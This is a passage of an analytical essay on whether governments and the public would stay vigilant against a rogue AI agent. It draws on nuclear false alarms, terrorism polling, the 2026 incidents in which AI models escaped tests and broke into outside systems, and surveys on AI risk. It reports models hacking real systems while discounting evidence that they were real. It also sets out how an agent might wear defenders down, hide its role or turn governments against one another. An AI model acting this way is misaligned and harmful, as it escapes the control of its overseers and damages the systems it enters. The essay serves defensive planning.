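American missile-warning crews are the best evidence that people can stay alert through many false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counts the calls in which command posts discussed possible missile launches. From January 1979 to June 1980, crews held 3,703 routine calls, almost seven a day, and another 147 about a possible threat to North America, about two a week. Four times, the officers went on to a more serious conference with senior commanders, but they never reached the last stage,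 which would have included the president.

Some of these alarms were frightening. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, an aide to the president's national security adviser, learned that a submarine had apparently launched a missile off Oregon. He later described wondering how to use the four or five minutes he had left (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). Radar had in fact detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

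On 9 November 1979, simulated data from a test appeared on the live warning screens as a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. According to Robert Gates's later account in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the national security adviser was a minute from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems had detected nothing.

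At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Within minutes, officers concluded that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing and the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had caused the error. When the same fault returned three days later, the bomber crews started their engines again, though habituated crews might have waited.

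Several features of the system probably helped them. The immediate response took little effort and was easy to reverse, because starting an engine did not commit anyone to war. Officers could compare the computer's messages with separate data from satellites and radars. Unlike the Danish police after the Copenhagen sightings, they also learned within minutes whether an alarm was false, and could then look for the cause.

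The safeguards were weaker than the crews' record suggests. Before the 1979 incident, NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the warning computers, had asked for a separate test system, but officials refused for lack of funds. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, reports that a separate test site was built afterwards. In later testimony, GAO put the cost of fixing the problems at more than $16 million. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that the same errors could have ended much worse during a crisis with Moscow.

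The crews also never faced a real attack, so their record shows that they kept answering alarms and didn't start a war by mistake, but not how often they would have caught real missiles. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled an attack that came after a burst of false data, but they had no answer. A rogue agent would try to create much the same situation. Before the 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Because of the alarms, he was told after June to compare two sources of data first under most conditions. This was a sensible change, but it would have helped an attacker who could corrupt one of the sources.

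### Fear of terrorism after 2001

Public fear can long outlast the attack that caused it. A Cato Institute paper by John Mueller and Mark Stewart collects American polls on terrorism from the decade and a half after 11 September 2001. Just after the attacks, 58 percent of respondents worried that they or a relative might become a victim. That share fell to about 40 percent by the end of the year and stayed there. In late 2013, more than 70 percent still thought an attack that killed many Americans was likely in the near future, the same share as just after the attacks.

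Mueller and Stewart expected the fear of terrorism to fade, because Islamist terrorists had killed about six people a year in the United States since 2001. They think it lasted mainly because people believed they faced a large, hostile and rather mysterious foreign conspiracy. A rogue AI agent that people knew about could easily inspire the same kind of fear. The killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 reassured Americans for only a few months, and people might likewise refuse to believe that defenders had deleted the last copy of an agent. *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state* (Mueller, 2023) presents such fear as a neglected reason that security institutions grew, and counterterrorism budgets did stay high.

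People can stay worried about a threat without staying vigilant, though. The share of Americans who called terrorism the country's most important problem never rose above 20 percent after 2002, because wars and the economy mattered more to people. Most people also barely changed their behaviour. Officials whose job was to watch for attacks could still miss a plain warning. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told American officials that he feared his son had become an extremist. On Christmas Day the son boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

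The September 11 attacks also killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning on live television. The polls are therefore better evidence of how long fear lasts after an unmistakable attack than of whether dozens of ambiguous faults would cause any fear.

### Judging from cases that went wrong

The Israeli and Minot cases are famous because vigilance failed, so they can't show how often it fails. For each warning that officials wrongly dismissed, there may be hundreds that they dismissed correctly and nobody investigated. Zeira reasoned in much the same way in the spring of 1973, when he was right, and in October, when he was wrong. If Egypt had postponed again, there would have been no inquiry. Investigators also know which warnings turned out to matter, so those warnings look clearer to them than they did to officials at the time.

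Comparisons within the American nuclear forces avoid part of this problem, because the stakes were much the same for all of them. The Defense Science Board found that the units in charge of land-based missiles, which had no other mission, had stayed tightly focused and still signed for each warhead that changed hands. Schlesinger's task force concluded that the Navy had also remained a credible steward, according to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Giving Credit Where Credit is Due* reports that Schlesinger attributed this to high morale and to the Navy keeping its nuclear mission "encapsulated". The bomber crews, who also had to prepare for conventional wars, grew careless.

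So a dedicated mission seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee vigilance. The task force saw some "fraying around the edges" in the Navy, and in 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had been cheating on proficiency tests. The comparison suggests that defenders against a rogue agent would be better served by a monitoring service with no other duties than by one that shares its staff with ordinary cybersecurity, where something more urgent will always come up.

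The two surprise attacks on Israel are also enough to disprove the claim that high stakes always keep people vigilant, because Israelis knew very well what a successful invasion might mean. Both times, they failed to stay vigilant even though they were still determined to defend themselves. Their resolve may even have made it easier to relax. Israel had won a crushing victory in 1967, and in 2023 it was far stronger than Hamas, so its officers had good reason to expect to win any war. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* quotes Aviv Kochavi, then head of Israeli military intelligence, warning of the danger of an organisation "enjoying a feeling of satisfaction" without constant doubt. Defenders with far more resources than a rogue agent might feel the same satisfaction.

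Israel recovered because neither attack destroyed the state. It lost ground and many lives, but it still had a government to order mobilisation and reservists to answer the call. An agent that had prepared well enough might leave nobody able to do either, and the defenders' resolve would then come too late.

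## How people have responded to AI incidents so far

Israelis had faced their enemies for decades before each of those failures. People have had far less time to get used to AI systems that break into computers, and most of their experience with such systems dates from 2026.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts one of the first cases, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, and OpenAI disclosed the incident in July. Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. That September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the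 systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

These incidents are only a partial test of the survival and harassment claims. In Anthropic's four cases, the models were pursuing tasks that testers had set, so they weren't rogue AI agents in the sense used here, and nobody was trying to exhaust anyone. The record also covers only months, while an exhaustion strategy might take decades. The incidents are still relevant because officials and the public faced a series of limited events whose meaning was open to dispute, at a time when well-known researchers were talking about extinction. If the survival claim is right, we would expect people to take such incidents seriously once they connect them with their own survival, whereas if the harassment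 claim is right, we would expect them to treat each one as minor and turn to other problems.

### What governments did

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, began investigating AI companies in the summer. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic warned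 that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The White House preferred to cooperate with AI companies. On 29 September it presented an executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force soon told the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix their causes.

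At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force started a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk, including "model control and accountability", but discussed no new laws or rules.

The European Commission gained powers on 2 August to enforce the EU's AI Act against the developers of such models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for information in the autumn because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. As of 6 December, it was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, and that the companies could face fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.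 But lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first test of how far the rules reach.

Governments reacted to incidents that did fairly little damage, which is some evidence that they won't dismiss small ones. But they reacted mostly through existing offices and laws. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive business practices, and it would have to argue that the companies assessed their risks badly. The subpoenas came three months after OpenAI's disclosure. Congress created a new agency about ten weeks after September 11, though that attack was a far greater shock.

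All these measures are aimed at companies. That makes sense when a company's own test caused the break-in, but a rogue agent has no executives to question and no sales on which to base a fine. The companies also did much of the attribution, because they could trace the break-ins to their own models and chose to disclose it. Defenders harassed by an agent outside anyone's control would have to do that work themselves. Subpoenas and lawsuits might make companies slower to admit to the next incident, which is presumably one reason for requiring them to report it.

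Stan describes a planned system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. If companies have to report every one of these, officials could soon be sorting through as many harmless alerts as analysts in security operations centres do.

### Concern is rising

The Existential Risk Observatory has the longest record of public awareness of the danger of human extinction from AI. Since December 2022, it has asked Americans to list three events that could "potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" and counted how many name AI. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't. The question doesn't mention AI, so it can't prompt that answer.

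| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and the summer's incidents caused the latest rise. In surveys of 300 people, chance is an unlikely explanation for differences above about seven points, so the ten-point rise is probably real. But the respondents came from an online panel, and the Observatory doesn't find the 34 percent very meaningful on its own. The share had also risen by nine points between April 2024 and December 2025, before any of the break-ins, so the incidents may have sped up a change already under way.

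Several larger polls followed in early autumn. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September thought the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

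Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Seventy-three percent were concerned (38 percent very and 35 percent somewhat), but a person can be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen and still think it very unlikely. In October, 64 percent told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

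Opinions of AI in general have changed less than awareness of extinction risk. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) calls this the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but it was only three points higher than in August, which is within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Few people seem to have changed their minds about AI as a whole because of the break-ins.

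The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would matter a great deal in a conflict with a rogue agent. Mack's theory of wartime unity requires people to see an outside threat as a threat to all of them, and so far one party takes this danger much more seriously than the other. It would also matter a great deal that 52 percent of people in Quinnipiac's poll were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. An agent that made its harassment look like the work of criminals or a foreign state would confirm what most people already expected.

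### Priority is another matter

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the American magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and did not name AI among their top two issues.

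If 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so without making AI a priority, only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and made AI a priority. That is about one in three of the people who named AI as a top issue. Rounding makes that share imprecise, but these voters were apparently not much more likely than voters in general to expect extinction. Most of them must have had other reasons for prioritizing AI, perhaps jobs or the effect on children.

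This seems to count against the survival claim, which assumes that people who see a threat to their survival will put it first. But some respondents may have agreed that extinction was likely without giving it much thought, or may have expected it only in the distant future. Others may have doubted that anyone could prevent it, which would have given them no reason to pay for defence. A government could win over those voters by showing that a particular defence works, but not by frightening them more.

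The Argument also conducted its poll a month before OpenAI's disclosure, too early to show whether the summer's events changed how people ranked AI against other issues. The autumn polls described above measured worry and support for rules, but didn't measure how important people considered AI compared with the cost of living or health care. Concern about AI rose during 2026, but these polls don't establish that people also gave it higher priority.

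An earlier survey suggests that American voters aren't alone in giving AI low priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI low among important problems, below war, unemployment, the climate and mental health. In various polls that the paper cites, about 60 percent said they were worried about losing control of AI, and that share had been holding steady.

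People do support strict rules when pollsters describe them. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". Thirty percent would stop work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent would slow it down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent put safe development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries. But people give up nothing by saying yes to a pollster, and the drawback in Quinnipiac's question is slower AI progress, which many respondents would welcome anyway. Jones's baseline calculation justified spending almost 16 percent of GDP a year, and we can't tell from these answers how many people would accept a tax increase of even one percent.

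Priorities can also change fast. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was already unpopular, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make voters care about AI in the same way.

### The message that moved people least

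Trippenbach and colleagues also tested directly whether the threat of extinction moves people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

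This method forces people to choose between messages. If respondents could rate every message from one to ten, many would give high marks to all of them. Each person saw 60 displays spread over 18 messages, so a typical message appeared three or four times, alongside different messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

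The researchers suggest that the messages may have failed because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. The test didn't examine any of these reasons, so they remain guesses. The ranking is also relative, so a theme can come last of six and still persuade many people. Three messages is a small sample, and a single badly received one about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. The researchers also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. They ran the test before the break-ins of 2026, while an AI escaping its makers was still largely hypothetical for most people.

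Even so, the prospect of losing jobs moved people more than the prospect of extinction, a far greater loss, which suggests that higher stakes don't necessarily persuade people more. This may help defenders, because an agent whose harassment closed workplaces or harmed children would give people reasons to resist even if they didn't believe in the risk of extinction. But an agent that understood public opinion would avoid such targets and confine itself to faults that mostly annoy system administrators. Focus groups also suggested that worry about jobs may not lead to political action, because many people thought it was up to them to retrain.

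### Would leaders act without a disaster?

Many people who work on AI risk expect governments to do little until a warning shot kills people, and some admit to hoping for one. Others think no disaster is needed. In most cases where politicians waited for a disaster before acting, the optimists argue, they were able to wait because their own lives weren't at risk. A rogue AI that killed everyone would kill presidents and ministers too. Once leaders understand this, they should treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. The main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had exploded one. On this view, the main things missing are attention and good information, which campaigns or fairly harmless incidents can supply.

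This applies the survival claim to a few hundred powerful people, and it also assumes that they know what they would lose. Sceptics reply that people rarely form such beliefs by reasoning from forecasts, and instead change their minds when something vivid happens. The vivid event may not have to be real. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a common example of fiction that changed opinions. Trippenbach and colleagues object that its audience already knew about Hiroshima and included many people who remembered the Second World War, so the film could draw on real memories.

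The nuclear precedent is less encouraging in another respect, because the governments that first understood the bomb raced to build it. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but failed to agree on terms, and by the 1980s each had tens of thousands of warheads. Leaders who come to see AI as a matter of war may conclude that they have to get the most powerful version before a rival does. Trump's announcement of the task force suggests similar reasoning. He wrote that it would make sure "America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), though he also promised to protect Americans' interests. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players who suspected China also prepared for a confrontation with it. Fear for their own lives may make leaders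 act, but a rogue agent would benefit if they acted against one another.

### Why a warning might fail

A more pessimistic argument is that most of the likely AI incidents would fail to meet at least one of the conditions for a warning shot. The incident has to come early enough, happen suddenly, and both shock and surprise people. People also have to blame AI for it and respond by restraining AI instead of demanding more of it for defence. If an AI helped somebody create a virus, for example, investigators might never prove it, since scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. Cyberattacks have done real damage for years, and if they get worse gradually, people may get used to each increase.

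People seem to respond more to how much an attack disrupts daily life than to how sophisticated it is. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, which then stopped pumping. Americans queued for petrol and the White House got involved, although the hackers had never touched the pipeline's controls. The 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was technically harder, but the power was back within hours and few people outside the security field remember the attack.

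This argument is less gloomy for harassment than for a single accident, because repeated incidents give the victims more chances to be warned. Suppose an incident has a 70 percent chance of meeting each of the six conditions, given that it has met the others. Its chance of meeting all six is then about 12 percent. With ten independent incidents, the chance that at least one works as a warning is about 71 percent.

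Real incidents wouldn't be independent, because each one makes the next less surprising. A careful agent would also focus on blame, the condition it can influence most. If it hid its role well enough that people had only a 5 percent chance of blaming AI for any one incident, the chance that at least one of the ten worked as a warning would fall from 71 to about 8 percent. The agent doesn't have to make its attacks dull or gradual as long as nobody can trace them. By the same reasoning, defenders would gain more from good forensic work than from making the public easier to alarm.

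The pessimists want a warning shot to stop companies from building more powerful AI, so they count it as a failure if governments respond by strengthening power grids and patching software. But that response would be very useful to defenders who already face a weak rogue agent, and the public might pay for it even if people ignore calls to halt AI development.

### The Lemoine effect

Early warnings may also make people less likely to heed later ones. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. It argues that the first alarm about any danger from AI comes too early and from the most easily alarmed person, so others rightly dismiss it. By the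 time the technology has improved enough to make the danger real, people have learned not to take it seriously.

Defenders make a similar mistake when they see 90 harmless events and lower their estimate of the danger. Even if no adversary arranged this sample, it is misleading because the earlier alarms were about weaker systems.

The break-ins of 2026 are an early test of this idea, and so far the evidence is against it. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) calls the world's response to earlier signs, such as models that tried to escape in contrived laboratory tests, a "collective shrug", and predicts that when AIs try a little harder to escape, it "won't be news". A year later the escapes were in the news for months, and agencies of two governments demanded documents about them. People had already heard many alarms about AI by then, but these incidents had real victims.

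Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that these were the first escapes of their kind. The effect concerns how people respond to later ones. If models break into a few companies every month for the next three years and nothing terrible follows, officials may treat the next case as routine, and that could be the one in which the model escapes permanently. No data on this will exist for some time.

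The supplement's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that people can easily draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. An AI clumsy enough to cause an obvious disaster and still lose is probably too weak to threaten humanity. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, AI companies might argue that they had to build better defensive AI faster. The book's example of a wasted warning is Covid-19. The mere possibility that the virus leaked from a laboratory might have persuaded governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research continued with few restrictions around the world, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. That fits the evidence on disaster preparedness, but a rogue agent, unlike a virus, gives people an enemy once they have identified it, and fear of an enemy lasted for years after 2001.

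The supplement also concedes that a small disaster could provoke a very strong response. After September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Something similar could happen with AI if officials have a plan ready. The example should worry defenders as much as it encourages them, since a rogue agent would benefit if a government responded against the wrong target. The American task force's 120 days end around 12 February 2027, and by then it should be clearer whether the US government has a plan for an AI that no company can switch off.
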